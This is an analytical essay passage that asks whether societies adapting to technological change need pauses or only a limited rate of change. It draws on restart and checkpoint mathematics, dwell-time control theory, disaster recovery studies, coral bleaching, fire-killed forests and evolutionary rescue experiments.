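The fishery example does not support saving up change and releasing it in large steps, because small, frequent harvests allow a larger yearly catch. The strongest case for pauses comes from *restarts*, in which a new change makes unfinished adaptive work obsolete and that work is lost. The college in the invented region, for example, had to start its course over after every job loss.

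Computer scientists have worked out what restarts cost, because a machine may fail in the middle of a long calculation. Jayasekara, Harwood and Karunasekera (2019), in *A Utilization Model for Optimization of Checkpoint Intervals*, considered failures that arrive at random at an average rate λ. If a task needs D years without interruption, an attempt succeeds with probability e^(−λD), so on average e^(λD) − 1 attempts fail before one succeeds. Adding the time wasted on failed attempts to the D years of the successful one gives

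expected time = (e^(λD) − 1)/λ

If a two-year task is interrupted once every two years on average (λ = 0.5), about 37 percent of attempts succeed. On average, the task fails 1.7 times, each failure wastes 0.84 years, and completion takes 3.4 years. With two interruptions a year (λ = 2), fewer than 2 percent of attempts succeed, and completion takes 26.8 years on average. Quadrupling the rate of interruptions makes the task take nearly eight times as long.

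Spacing makes a large difference here even at a fixed average rate. Suppose interruptions average one a year. If they come exactly every twelve months, nobody ever finishes a two-year task. If they come at random, the task takes 6.4 years on average, because some gaps are long enough to finish it. If three arrive together every three years, the task takes less than four years, whenever it starts. Bunching therefore helps here, whereas in the fishery, bunching the catch led to collapse.

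Interruptions delay long tasks the most when each interruption forces the task to start over. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over*, Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues (2007) proved that if there is no upper limit on how long a task might need, total completion times are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme delays are far more common than an exponential distribution would predict. Suppose task lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of two years, and random interruptions come at least once every two years on average. Every task eventually gets finished, but the average completion time is infinite because a few very long tasks dominate it. Such a society could finish most of its adjustments on time and still spend generations on the longest ones.

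### Keeping partial work

The restart formula assumes that an interruption destroys all the work done so far. Asmussen and colleagues contrasted this with systems that can resume a task where they left off. In those systems, a two-year task needs only two years of work, however many interruptions there are. They also described systems that drop the interrupted task and start another. Legislators may do something similar when technology overtakes a bill they are still drafting.

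In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) illustrated the value of partial work that holds together with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers often interrupt both men by phone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses only a few parts' work when he is interrupted. Assuming a 1 percent chance of an interruption with each part, Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch.

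Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch, according to the exact formula in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010). At a minute per part, Hora finishes a watch in 20 hours, while Tempus needs more than four years of nonstop work. Tempus could have saved his shop by unplugging the phone or by copying Hora's design.

Saving partial work usually takes some effort of its own. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) includes a formula for the total time when a computer saves its progress at regular intervals. Applied to the two-year task with two random interruptions a year, and assuming that each save takes a month, it gives these results:

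| Time from one save to the next | Total time |
|---|---|
| No saves | 26.8 years |
| 12 months | 7.0 years |
| 4 months | 3.8 years |
| 2 months | 4.7 years |

Saving too often wastes time on the saves. Jayasekara and colleagues found that the best interval between saves depends only on how long a save takes and how often interruptions happen, not on how long it takes to restart after one. In a training scheme, a save might be a certificate for each completed module that employers accept even if the full course becomes obsolete.

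Making unfinished work less sensitive to change also protects it. If changes come twice a year and every one makes the work obsolete, a two-year task takes 26.8 years. If only one change in four does, the task takes 3.4 years, the same as with one destructive change every two years. A course in bookkeeping principles presumably stays useful through more software releases than a course in one accounting program.

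Neither remedy works for some tasks. To learn how using a product for five years affects children, researchers have to follow children who use it for five years. They can't learn this from five one-year studies of different products. The case for pauses is strong for such work, at least if each new version makes results from the old one useless.

### A limit on the average and a limit on bursts

Control engineers have a rule that lies between a compulsory pause and a limit on the average rate. They sometimes design machines that switch among several controllers. Each controller would bring the machine to rest if used alone, but rapid switching can make the machine unstable. A simple safeguard is a minimum gap between switches, called a *dwell time*.

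Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that some gaps can be shorter, as long as the switching is slow on average. Their rule limits the number of switches, N, in every period of length t:

N ≤ N₀ + t/τ

Here τ is the *average dwell time*, and N₀, the *chatter bound*, limits how many switches can come in a burst. The operator gains one switch every τ years and can save up at most N₀ of them. Hespanha and Morse showed that if τ is long enough, the machine settles down whatever the value of N₀.

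To see why, suppose that a machine's distance from rest halves every year, and that a switch at worst doubles it. After t years and N switches, the distance is at most 2^(N − t) times what it was at the start. The rule limits N to N₀ + t/τ, so this factor is at most 2^(N₀ + t/τ − t), which shrinks towards zero whenever τ is longer than one year. The chatter bound, N₀, affects only how large the distance can get in the meantime. With N₀ = 3, a burst of switches can multiply the distance by eight before it starts to fall.

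For a system with a threshold, an eightfold swing could be fatal, so the limit on bursts matters as much as the average. In the linear model with shocks of size S, the same rule keeps the lag from exceeding

S × (N₀ + 1/(e^(kτ) − 1))

With k = 0.2 and shocks of five units arriving five years apart on average, the lag can reach 7.9 units if N₀ is 1, 12.9 if N₀ is 2, and 17.9 if N₀ is 3. A society with a threshold of 15 units could therefore allow two shocks at once but not three.

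The rule includes versions of both the pause view and the rate view. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) points out that N₀ = 1 is the same as a strict minimum gap, which is the pause view. A larger N₀ brings the rule closer to a simple limit on the rate. Bursts still need some limit, because a long-run average alone permits ever-larger bursts, as long as the quiet periods between them also lengthen.

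Della Rossa and Tanwani also found that a gap long enough to guarantee stability if it is a strict minimum may be too short if it is only an average. A government that replaced a compulsory two-year pause with an average of one change every two years might therefore lose that protection, and would need a longer average to be safe.

Compulsory pauses can also do harm by delaying corrections. Hespanha and Morse noted that a fixed dwell time forces a machine to keep using a bad controller until the time is up, and some machines can run out of control before then. Similarly, a regulator who must leave every new rule in place for two years can't withdraw a failing one sooner. Hespanha and Morse analysed an alternative in which the machine switches only when another controller's recent performance is better by a set margin. With suitable settings, this keeps switching slow on average without a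 compulsory wait.

The mathematics applies only loosely to society. It assumes that every controller, left alone, would bring the machine to the same resting point, whereas a new technology often changes what a well-adjusted society would look like. Tanwani (2022), in *ISS of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions*, noted that engineers also use dwell times for systems whose state jumps, which is closer to a shock. But longer pauses would not help a society that could not recover from one of the changes even with unlimited time.

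An average dwell time also helps with tasks that must start over after each interruption, as long as the average gap is longer than the task. Interruptions can come too close together only until they use up the allowance for bursts, so a long enough gap must eventually appear. But with an average gap of three years and bursts of up to three interruptions, a two-year task could take almost 14 years if interruptions keep arriving just before it is finished. With a strict minimum gap of three years, it would take less than four.

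## What happens when disasters strike before recovery is complete?

Researchers can use mathematical models to work out what an interrupted recovery would do under given assumptions, but they can also observe what happens in real cities, where disasters strike at intervals nobody chose.

In 1977, after studying San Francisco's rebuilding from the earthquake and fire of 1906, the geographers Robert Kates and David Pijawka divided disaster recovery into four overlapping periods. In the emergency period, people search for survivors, shelter the homeless and clear the main roads. During restoration, they repair what they can, such as the electricity supply. During reconstruction, they replace the lost houses, infrastructure and jobs. The final period often goes to memorials and improvements. San Francisco's emergency lasted 4 weeks, its restoration 40 weeks and its reconstruction 9 years. *Reconstruction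 of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina* (Kates, Colten and colleagues, 2007) reports that studies of other earthquakes and floods found a similar pattern, in which restoration and reconstruction each take about ten times as long as the period before.

Hurricane Katrina flooded about 80 percent of New Orleans in August 2005. A year later, Kates and colleagues used the tenfold rule to estimate how long the city would take to recover. They counted six weeks of emergency, until the pumps had drained the streets, which implied 60 weeks of restoration, though the levees were nearly repaired after 40. Multiplying 40 and 60 weeks by ten gave 8 to 11 years of reconstruction. The estimate depends heavily on when the emergency is considered over. The last emergency shelters closed after 14 weeks, and using that figure instead of six gives almost 27 years.

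The timetable assumes that no other disaster will strike during rebuilding. That is doubtful for New Orleans, which had 27 major floods and hurricanes in 288 years, or about one every 11 years. If they came at random, only about four in ten of the gaps between them would be long enough for ten years of rebuilding. However, most of these disasters were much smaller than Katrina, and their damage presumably took less time to repair.

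It also assumes that there is an earlier state to return to. New Orleans had already lost about 30 percent of its population between 1960 and 2005, and Kates and colleagues expected the flood to speed up the decline, since disasters tend to accelerate existing trends. The city had 29 percent fewer residents in 2010 than in 2000, according to *Predictors of Business Return in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina*. Reconstruction was projected to take longer than the five years that had passed since the flood, but many of those who left had presumably settled elsewhere by then. In San Francisco, 74 percent of unskilled workers in a sample from the city directories had left the area a year after the earthquake, compared with 40 percent of white-collar workers. A rebuilt city may therefore house different people from the ones who lost their homes.

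### When rebuilding cannot catch up

Standard models of economic growth treat disasters as a little extra wear and tear on buildings and machines. Hallegatte and Hourcade (2006), in *Why economic dynamics matter in assessing climate change damages*, built a model in which repairs can fall behind. Let ξ be the share of the economy's productive capital that disasters have left intact. If a disaster destroys 3 percent of the capital, output immediately falls by 3 percent. Rebuilding then raises ξ at the rate

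dξ/dt = R/K

where K is the capital the economy would have without the damage and R is yearly spending on rebuilding. The important assumption is that R cannot exceed a fixed share, f, of all investment. Money alone does not remove this limit. After storms hit France in 1999, there were too few roofers, and repairs took several years. Germany spread €10 billion of rebuilding after its 2002 floods over more than three years, although the sum was small compared with the country's total investment.

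Hallegatte and Hourcade's best guess for f was 5 percent, which allows an economy like the European Union's to rebuild capital worth about 1 percent of GDP each year. They chose this value because it gave roughly the right results for Turkey's 1999 Marmara earthquake, the only disaster they checked the model against. The model reproduced the two years of rebuilding and the initial fall in output, but it produced a second-year rebound of only 0.2 percent of GDP, whereas the World Bank had expected about 1 percent.

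The table gives the total output that the model economy loses after a single disaster. All figures are percentages of one year's GDP.

| Direct damage | Output lost if f = 10% | Output lost if f = 5% | Output lost if f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 22.1 |

When the limit on rebuilding binds, doubling the damage also doubles the repair time, so lost output can rise almost fourfold. If two disasters that each destroy 2.5 percent of GDP strike back to back, they do the same damage as one of 5 percent. With the rebuilding limit, f, at 1 percent, the lost output is then about 22 percent of GDP, compared with about 13 percent if the economy finishes rebuilding before the second disaster. With f at 10 percent, the losses are 6 and 5 percent respectively. A long pause therefore helps a country that rebuilds slowly much more than one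 that rebuilds fast.

Hallegatte and Hourcade then simulated random sequences of floods, storms, droughts and heatwaves. At the frequency and severity Europe was used to, direct damage averaged about 0.05 percent of GDP a year, and the economy repaired it easily. They next multiplied both the frequency of disasters and their average cost by up to six. In a standard growth model, yearly losses rose smoothly to about 2 percent of GDP. In their own model, each value of f had a threshold beyond which losses rose steeply. Beyond that threshold, the economy enters what they called "perpetual reconstruction", in which it never finishes repairing the damage from one disaster before the next strikes, and money that would have paid for new capital goes into replacing the old.

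The threshold is the point where disasters cause more damage each year than the economy can repair. By a rough calculation, with f at 5 percent the economy can repair about 22 times Europe's average annual damage, so it reaches the threshold when the frequency and severity of disasters have both risen about 4.7-fold. With f at 1 percent, a 2.1-fold rise in each is enough. Losses start to climb somewhat earlier, because disasters sometimes cluster by chance, as products did at the safety office with its backlog.

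The threshold is therefore a limit on damage per year, which fits the view that society needs only a bounded rate of change. Pauses still reduce losses when damage is below that limit.

Hallegatte and Hourcade suggested that this mechanism may help keep some poor countries poor. Their example was Guatemala, which went through Hurricane Mitch in 1998, then three years of drought and another hurricane in 2001. But Guatemala had also just come out of a 36-year civil war, so its poverty is weak evidence for the model.

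### Does income recover once a storm has passed?

A cyclone is over within days, so if people needed only a pause to recover, a country's income should eventually return to its earlier trend. Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, tested this with some 6,700 cyclones. They used weather records to reconstruct the winds each country experienced every year from 1950 to 2008, and compared each country's growth before and after it was hit. Where a storm goes in a given year is largely a matter of chance, so the study is about as close to an experiment as research on national economies gets.

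"The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth" found that national incomes did not recover from cyclones within twenty years. Each additional metre per second of wind, averaged over the country and the year, left income per person 0.37 percent lower two decades later. For a year at the 90th percentile of exposure, the loss was 7.4 percent, about the same as other researchers had found ten years after a banking crisis. Rich and poor countries lost similar shares of their income.

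Growth in these countries slowed slightly for about fifteen years and then returned to roughly its old rate. They did not become poorer in absolute terms, but growth never sped up enough to make up the loss, so they settled on a new, lower trend instead of returning to the old one.

The result held up in most of Hsiang and Jina's checks. When they shuffled the storms among countries and years 10,000 times, they almost never got an estimate as large as the real one. When they controlled for temperature and rainfall, the twenty-year loss fell from 0.37 to 0.18 percent and was no longer statistically significant. But the weather data left out many small islands. When they kept those controls but dropped the countries that cyclones never reach, the loss was 0.30 percent and significant again.

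Hsiang and Jina's larger claims are harder to believe. They simulated economic history without cyclones and concluded that storms explain a gap of 6.2 percentage points between the yearly growth rates of China and the Philippines. The actual gap was 5.6 points, so China's economic reforms would have contributed nothing to it. Hsiang and Jina themselves urged caution about these simulations. Their estimate may be too high because people who live with frequent storms save, build and insure with storms in mind. If so, adding up the cost of one additional storm over decades is a poor way to estimate how such a country would have developed without any.

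The finding is awkward for the pause view, since twenty years were not enough to restore the income lost to a storm. But it provides little evidence about spacing, because Hsiang and Jina's method adds together the effects of successive storms. It therefore cannot show whether a second storm does more harm when it arrives halfway through the recovery from the first.

### How one disaster worsens the next

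Evidence on interrupted recovery comes mostly from case studies. *A framework for research on recurrent acute disasters* (Machlis, Román and Pickett, 2022) used the term "legacy conditions" for whatever one disaster leaves behind that changes the effects of the next. In September 2017, Hurricane Irma passed close to Puerto Rico, soaking the ground and weakening the power grid. The island sent emergency supplies to neighbours that had fared worse, and two weeks after Irma, Hurricane Maria hit it directly. In early 2020, earthquakes struck the municipality of Guánica, where Maria had destroyed or severely damaged about 18 percent of the occupied homes.

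Machlis and colleagues listed the time between disasters as one of six factors that determine the effect of the second. The others include what people do with that time and whether the two disasters hit the same area. The first disaster's effects can also fade or get worse by themselves. A damaged roof that nobody repairs lets in more rain each year, so a longer gap would help only if someone used it to fix the roof.

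Buijs, Sauer and colleagues (2026) collected many similar cases in *Exploring recovery complexity in the context of consecutive disasters*. Some buildings weakened by Nepal's 2015 earthquake suffered up to 300 percent more damage in flash floods two years later. In Mozambique, the government was moving 30,000 families to higher ground after floods in 2007 when floods in 2008 displaced another 21,000. The extra cost delayed the programme, and the protection it would have given against further floods, for several years.

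Debt can carry harm forward in the same way. Buijs and colleagues cited 2025 simulations by Sauer and others in which middle-income households that would probably recover quickly from one disaster risked falling into poverty after several. Insurance speeds up recovery, but repeated disasters can drive insurers out, as wildfires did in parts of California. Buijs and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate how interrupting recovery does harm, so they cannot show how often this happens or how long a gap between disasters would have prevented it.

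Distress from one disaster can also carry over to the next. Garfin, Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Repeated Exposure to Hurricanes and Mental Health*, surveyed 1,637 Floridians in the days around Hurricane Irma's arrival. They surveyed most of them again a month later, and 1,113 of them after Hurricane Michael struck in October 2018. Each extra point of post-traumatic stress after Irma, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.42 extra points after Michael, after adjusting for earlier diagnoses of depression and anxiety and for exposure to both storms.

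People who had suffered losses in Irma but had few symptoms a month later were not noticeably worse off after Michael. This fits the idea that a second shock is more harmful to people who have not recovered from the first, but some people may also report more distress after any event. Only about a tenth of those in the last survey were directly exposed to Michael. Because the two storms came thirteen months apart for everyone, the study cannot show whether a longer gap would have helped.

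### What people learn from repeated disasters

Repeated shocks can also leave people better prepared. Machlis and colleagues suggested that Maria made Puerto Ricans more alert to health risks, which may have contributed to the island's high COVID-19 vaccination rate. Hsiang and Jina found that wind of a given strength did about eight times as much lasting damage to income in the fifth of countries least exposed to cyclones as it typically did in the three most exposed fifths. Countries that expect storms have more reason to pay for sea walls and early warnings. But they might also differ in other ways, and frequent storms may still cost them more in total.

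*The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) tests this more directly by comparing pairs of floods and pairs of droughts in the same place. According to Buijs and colleagues' summary of the results, the benefits of experience were clearest when the second event was of the same kind as the first and no more severe. They also cited 2025 work by Hochrainer-Stigler and others, which found that moderate floods encourage learning, while extreme or constant flooding uses up the money and skilled people needed to act on what was learned.

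The history of New Orleans shows why the severity of the second disaster matters. The city generally built its levees to withstand the last flood, at one time making them a foot higher than the previous high-water mark. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, larger levees doubled the protected area, and planners counted the new development behind them as one of the benefits. Kates and colleagues described this as a general pattern, in which protection against frequent, smaller disasters encourages building that makes a rare, larger one catastrophic.

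The quiet years before Katrina gave the city time to rebuild, but it used much of that time to expand into low-lying land. After Katrina, residents overwhelmingly rejected proposals to halt construction. City leaders took ten months after the flood to agree on how to plan the neighbourhoods, and by then the city had issued more than 38,000 building permits. Many owners got their damage estimates lowered so that they could rebuild without raising their houses. Residents had good reasons to want their homes back quickly, but a slower recovery could have been safer.

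### From floods to new technology

A longer gap between hurricanes has no downside, but spacing out useful technologies delays their benefits. Someone waiting for a new medical treatment could die during the pause. Evidence that closely spaced disasters do more harm is therefore not enough to justify spacing out inventions, because the harm avoided would also have to outweigh the delayed benefits.

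The San Francisco timetable hardly applies to technology, because it ends when a city has replaced what it lost, which is the wrong standard for technological change. The limit on rebuilding is more useful, since a society has only so many teachers to retrain people and officials to write new rules. Technology can add to that capacity as well as use it up, for example by helping people learn faster. But it can also force a society to start adapting all over again, while a flood rarely forces recovery to restart. Mozambique, for example, still needed to move its 30,000 families after the second flood. Society could therefore need pauses between new technologies more than it needs them between disasters.

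The evidence on learning probably applies too, with the same limits. A school that has rewritten its exam rules for one chatbot can use most of them for the next. That experience would help less if the next technology did something quite different, or did the same thing far better than anyone had prepared for.

Technology changes conditions permanently, so the closest comparison may be a different experiment with Hallegatte and Hourcade's model, in which they permanently lowered productivity by 10 percent. When the whole drop came at once, unemployment peaked 3 percentage points above normal after two years and took about ten years to come back down. Spreading the drop over 20 years, without pauses, kept the rise in unemployment to at most half a point, and spreading it over 40 years kept it below 0.2 points. Most new technology raises productivity, so the comparison holds at best for people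 whose skills lose value. Hallegatte and Hourcade also deliberately left out lasting effects of the transition, so everyone in the model who loses a job to the shock eventually gets back to work.

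## Which living systems need recovery time between disturbances?

After a flood, people rebuild under the same conditions as before, but after a permanent fall in productivity they have to live under new ones. Ecologists call the first kind of change a *pulse* and the second a *press*. In 1984, Bender, Case and Gilpin described how experiments of each kind can measure the way species affect each other. In a pulse experiment, researchers change the numbers of a species once, for example by removing half the snails from a rock pool, and watch the community return to its earlier state. In a press experiment, they keep the snails out until the other species settle at new numbers. Bender and colleagues warned that press experiments are easy to misread, especially if researchers leave some species out of the study. The effects of a lasting change have time to spread through the omitted species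 and back to the ones under study.

Ecologists now call a heatwave a pulse disturbance and a new dam a press disturbance. In 2000 the stream ecologist P. S. Lake added the *ramp*, a disturbance that keeps getting stronger, such as a lengthening drought. An invention that arrives once and stays is closest to a press, while steady technological change is a ramp.

### Corals between heatwaves

Reef-building corals get much of their food from algae that live in their tissues. When the water is too hot, corals lose these algae and their white skeletons show through, which is called bleaching. Bleached corals are still alive, but many die if the bleaching lasts for months.

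*Spatial and temporal patterns of mass bleaching of corals in the Anthropocene* (Hughes, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) compiles the bleaching history of 100 reef locations in 54 countries from 1980 to 2016. It estimates that severe bleaching, which affects more than 30 percent of the corals, occurred at a given location about once every 27 years in the early 1980s and once every 5.9 years by 2016. A third of the gaps between severe bleachings since 2000 lasted three years or less. The fastest-growing corals generally need 10 to 15 years to recover, and a full mix of species needs far longer.

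Such recovery times are hard to measure because another disturbance usually interrupts recovery. Palau, in the western Pacific, was an exception. By 2001, more than 80 percent of its 315 reefs had almost no *Acropora*, a fast-growing coral, but the western reefs then went 14 years without a major disturbance and recovered. Researchers at James Cook University concluded from the western reefs that recovery takes at least 9 to 12 years without another disturbance.

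The gap between global bleaching events has not widened since. The fourth event began in 2023 and probably ended in 2025, after heat strong enough to cause bleaching had reached about 84 percent of the world's reef area, according to NOAA Coral Reef Watch's *Current Global Bleaching* (2026). The Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network's *The most intense global coral bleaching event on record has likely ended* (2026) puts that share at 21 percent for the first event in 1998, 37 percent for 2010 and 68 percent for 2014 to 2017. Every strong El Niño since 1998 has coincided with a global event, according to the same source. *Super El Niño could bleach Pacific coral reefs* (Ilanko, December 2026) reported forecasts of a record El Niño with marine heatwaves across the Pacific, so a fifth event could begin less than two years after the fourth ended.

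Each of the four events coincided with the loss of between 6.5 and 9.9 percent of the world's hard coral, according to GCRMN's *Status of Coral Reefs of the World* (2026). Coral cover rose by 6 percent between 2017 and 2019 but has never returned to its 1980–2009 average. Between 2023 and 2024 it fell by 8.9 percent, the largest single-year drop on record. In the network's simulations, cover keeps declining if major disturbances come more than once a decade.

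This is weaker support for the pause view than it looks, because the heatwaves also became more widespread and intense as the gaps between them shortened. Reefs had to recover from larger shocks in less time, and observations of the decline alone can't separate the two causes. Outcomes also varied across the network's ten regions. Four lost coral, four showed no clear long-term change, and South Asia and the western Indian Ocean gained it, though from a poor starting point.

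A bounded rate of change doesn't guarantee recovery time, because slow, steady change can reach a living system as a series of increasingly frequent shocks. The sea surface over coral reefs warmed by 0.81 °C between 1985 and 2025, or about 0.02 °C a year. Yet Hughes and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much a location had warmed over the long term and how often it had bleached. They took this as a sign that short bursts of extreme heat, on top of the much smaller trend, cause each bleaching. As the trend continues, even at the same rate, ordinary variation in the weather carries the water past the corals' limit more often, which can shorten the pauses between bleachings.

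### Dividing the interval by the recovery time

Whether six or sixty years is a long interval between disturbances depends on how long recovery takes. *A Revised Concept of Landscape Equilibrium* (Turner, Romme and colleagues, 1993) compared very different landscapes by dividing the usual interval between disturbances by the time a patch of land takes to recover, and the area of a typical disturbance by the area of the whole landscape. In the simulations, landscapes with small disturbances and long intervals looked much the same from year to year. Large disturbances made a landscape vary widely, but it could still recover if they were rare enough. Landscapes were liable to crash or change into something else when disturbances were large and returned before recovery was complete.

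The table shows how the average share of land patches that are mature depends on the first ratio. The calculation assumes that each disturbance restarts a patch's recovery from zero, and that a patch is mature once it has gone undisturbed for the full recovery time.

| Interval divided by recovery time | Disturbances at exact intervals | Disturbances at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 0% | 37% |
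| 2 | 50% | 61% |
| 5 | 80% | 82% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% |

Regular timing is worse when the ratio is low, because no patch ever has a long gap between disturbances by chance. At a ratio of 10, timing hardly matters.

For fast-growing corals, the estimates by Hughes and colleagues imply that the ratio fell from around 2 in the early 1980s to around 0.5 in 2016. If every severe bleaching wiped a reef out, the share of mature reefs would have dropped by about three-quarters or more, but world coral cover has fallen by about a tenth. Cover is a crude measure, since young corals count as much as old ones of the same area, but such a large difference suggests that many corals survive a severe bleaching. Walker (2024), in *Past disturbances and local conditions influence the recovery rates of coral reefs*, points out that a reef can recover rapidly from surviving corals, but one that has lost nearly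 all of them depends on larvae from elsewhere and may need decades. The recovery time therefore depends on how bad the last shock was, so a society using the ratio would have to re-estimate it after each shock.

### Trees that burn before they can seed

Plants that are killed by fire and return only from seed show most clearly why some living systems need time between disturbances. In the mountain ash forests of south-eastern Australia, a severe fire kills the adult trees but releases the seeds stored in their crowns, and many seedlings grow in the ashes. The seedlings need roughly 20 years to bear much seed. If another severe fire kills them before then, the forest disappears unless seed arrives from unburned trees nearby.

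Suppose a forest stand burns twice in a century. It regrows both times if the fires are 50 years apart, but it is lost if they are ten years apart. The spacing of the fires therefore matters even when their number per century is the same, which most examples of pauses fail to show.

*Abrupt fire regime change may cause landscape-wide loss of mature obligate seeder forests* (Bowman, Murphy and colleagues, 2014) documented the process in alpine ash, a related tree. A severe fire killed the adults and set off mass regeneration, but a second fire soon afterwards killed 97 percent of the young trees. The regrowth was also more flammable than the old forest, so the first fire made a second more likely.

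The pause between fires can also be too long for mountain ash. Its seedlings don't grow well in deep shade, so a forest that goes several centuries without a fire can turn into rainforest. Many other eucalypts don't need the interval that mountain ash needs, because they keep their roots through a fire and resprout from buds beneath their bark or at their base instead of starting over from seed.

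### Disturbances that compound

Paine, Tegner and Johnson (1998) argued in *Compounded Perturbations Yield Ecological Surprises* that this danger is general. Species have evolved with storms, fires and eruptions, so even a very large disturbance usually doesn't change a community's character in the long run. They thought lasting change was more likely when another disturbance struck before the community would normally have recovered. To judge whether disturbances are too frequent for a community, they suggested looking at how old its members are when they first reproduce and how far their offspring can travel.

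Paine and colleagues supported the argument with six cases of communities that seemed to have moved into a new state after several disturbances, sometimes three or more. The cases make the mechanism plausible, but they were picked because something surprising had happened, so we can't tell from them how many communities went through the same sequence and recovered.

On part of the Great Barrier Reef, Madin (2018) recorded a fall in coral cover from 36 percent of the survey area before Cyclone Ita to 7 percent in 2017, after further cyclone damage and then bleaching. The average number of species in each survey strip fell from ten to four. The cyclones did patchy damage that depended on the direction of the waves, but bleaching struck much more evenly and reached corals that the waves had spared. A second shock of a different kind can therefore remove the patches from which a reef would have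 recovered. It is harder to tell whether the shocks together did more damage than they would have done separately, because no similar reef went through only one of them.

### Following a moving optimum

Other populations can live with change that never stops. Lynch and Lande (1993), in *Evolution and Extinction in Response to Environmental Change*, modelled a population in which the best value of some trait, the *optimum*, keeps moving. Imagine plants in a warming climate, where the best date to flower gets earlier every year. Plants that flower close to the best date leave the most offspring, who inherit part of the tendency. The average flowering date therefore moves towards the optimum, and it moves faster the further behind it is:

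change in the average per generation = (G/V) × lag

G is the amount of heritable variation in the trait. V measures how little a mismatch with the environment harms the plant, so if V is large, a plant that flowers on the wrong date still does fairly well. When the optimum moves at a steady rate v, the lag settles at vV/G. This is the same balance as in the linear model of adaptation, with the biological ratio G/V as the fraction of the lag that closes in each generation.

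The lag costs the population offspring. If b is its highest possible growth rate per generation, its actual growth rate is b − lag²/2V, as long as it has room to grow. The population can sustain a lag of up to √(2bV), which gives

critical rate = G√(2b/V)

Suppose the trait is measured in standard deviations, the typical spread between individuals, and let G = 0.5, V = 25 and b = 0.5. The population closes 2 percent of its lag per generation, survives a lag of up to 5 units, and has a critical rate of 0.1 units per generation. If the optimum moves at 0.08 units per generation, the lag settles at 4 and the population could still grow by about 20 percent a generation. If it moves at 0.12, the lag approaches 6 and the population eventually shrinks by about 20 percent a generation. But a population that starts at the optimum takes about 90 generations to reach a lag of 5 and begin shrinking.

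Because the harm rises with the square of the lag, pauses make matters worse in this model if the average rate of change stays the same. The population can follow a steady change of 0.08 units per generation indefinitely. If the same change comes in jumps of 4 units every 50 generations, each jump eventually cuts the population by about four-fifths before it recovers. With jumps of 8 units every 100 generations, each would cut it by a factor of several million, so a population of a million would die out, much as larger and rarer harvests ruined the imaginary fishery.

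All this assumes that heritable variation never declines. In *Evolution and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, Bürger and Lynch (1995) simulated populations of limited size, in which variation depends on mutation and chance. Variation sometimes fell temporarily, which slowed adaptation enough to cause extinctions that a very large population would have avoided. They found that the highest sustainable rate of environmental change could be considerably less than a tenth of a standard deviation per generation. Walters (2019) notes that mutation can sustain adaptation when the environment changes slowly.

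A pause might therefore help a small or depleted population by giving its numbers and variation time to build up. This would restore its capacity to adapt, as well as reduce the lag.

### Bacteria and a rising antibiotic

Lindsey, Gallie and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate of environmental change*, tested how the speed of environmental change affects the bacterium *E. coli*. "Evolutionary rescue" means that a population escapes extinction by evolving. According to *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, Gomulkiewicz and Holt coined the term for populations that face an abrupt change.

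As Macmillan's *Apply What You’ve Learned* describes it, the design comes close to a fair comparison. The researchers grew 1,255 populations and repeatedly transferred some of each into fresh liquid. All the populations went through the same number of transfers, starting without the antibiotic rifampicin and ending at the same maximum dose. One group went to the maximum right after the first transfer, another reached it halfway through the experiment, and a third reached it at the end.

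Populations were more likely to die out when the dose rose faster. Part of the reason is that a slower rise leaves more bacteria alive, and each of them might produce a useful mutation. Lindsey and colleagues found another reason when they took mutations from populations that had survived a gradual or moderate rise and engineered them one at a time into bacteria. Some protected the bacteria only at low doses but made possible further mutations that worked at the maximum dose. Benjamin Kerr, who led the laboratory, told the University of Washington that this two-step path "is not available" to a population suddenly exposed to the high dose. Such populations survived only if a single mutation was enough.

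The group that went straight to the maximum dose had the longest quiet period, nearly the whole experiment, and did worst. A pause can't help a population that the shock has already killed. The gradual group had no comparable pause and did better. The comparison somewhat favors the gradual group, because it spent the least time at the full dose. The experiment also didn't test small steps with long rests between them, so it is stronger evidence against sudden change than against pauses.

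In a later laboratory study, *Adaptive Laboratory Evolution of Antibiotic Resistance Using Different Selection Regimes*, bacteria died out when researchers kept raising the antibiotic dose by 50 or 100 percent at a time. Populations often shrank first, so fewer cells, with less genetic variety, moved on to the next dose. This suggests a vicious circle, in which shrinking populations become less able to adapt to the next increase.

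Slower change is not always safer, though. Uecker (2014) modelled a species spread over several patches of habitat and found that rescue is sometimes more likely when the whole habitat deteriorates quickly than when it deteriorates progressively, mainly if individuals migrate a lot and compete strongly. Presumably, during progressive deterioration, migrants of the old type keep arriving from the patches that are still good and crowd out the few individuals that could live in the new conditions.

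### Why some need the interval

The ash forest needs time between fires because half-grown trees can't reseed it, and each fire destroys all the regrowth since the last one. The bacteria don't need a pause as the dose gradually rises, because every surviving generation can reproduce. Partial resistance helps them immediately while the dose is still low, so selection favors each step toward higher resistance.

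Continuous change is much less dangerous to a system that can replenish what it uses to adapt while the change is under way. Large populations of bacteria keep producing new mutations as the dose rises, but a forest's stock of seed is empty after a fire and refills only once the young trees mature.

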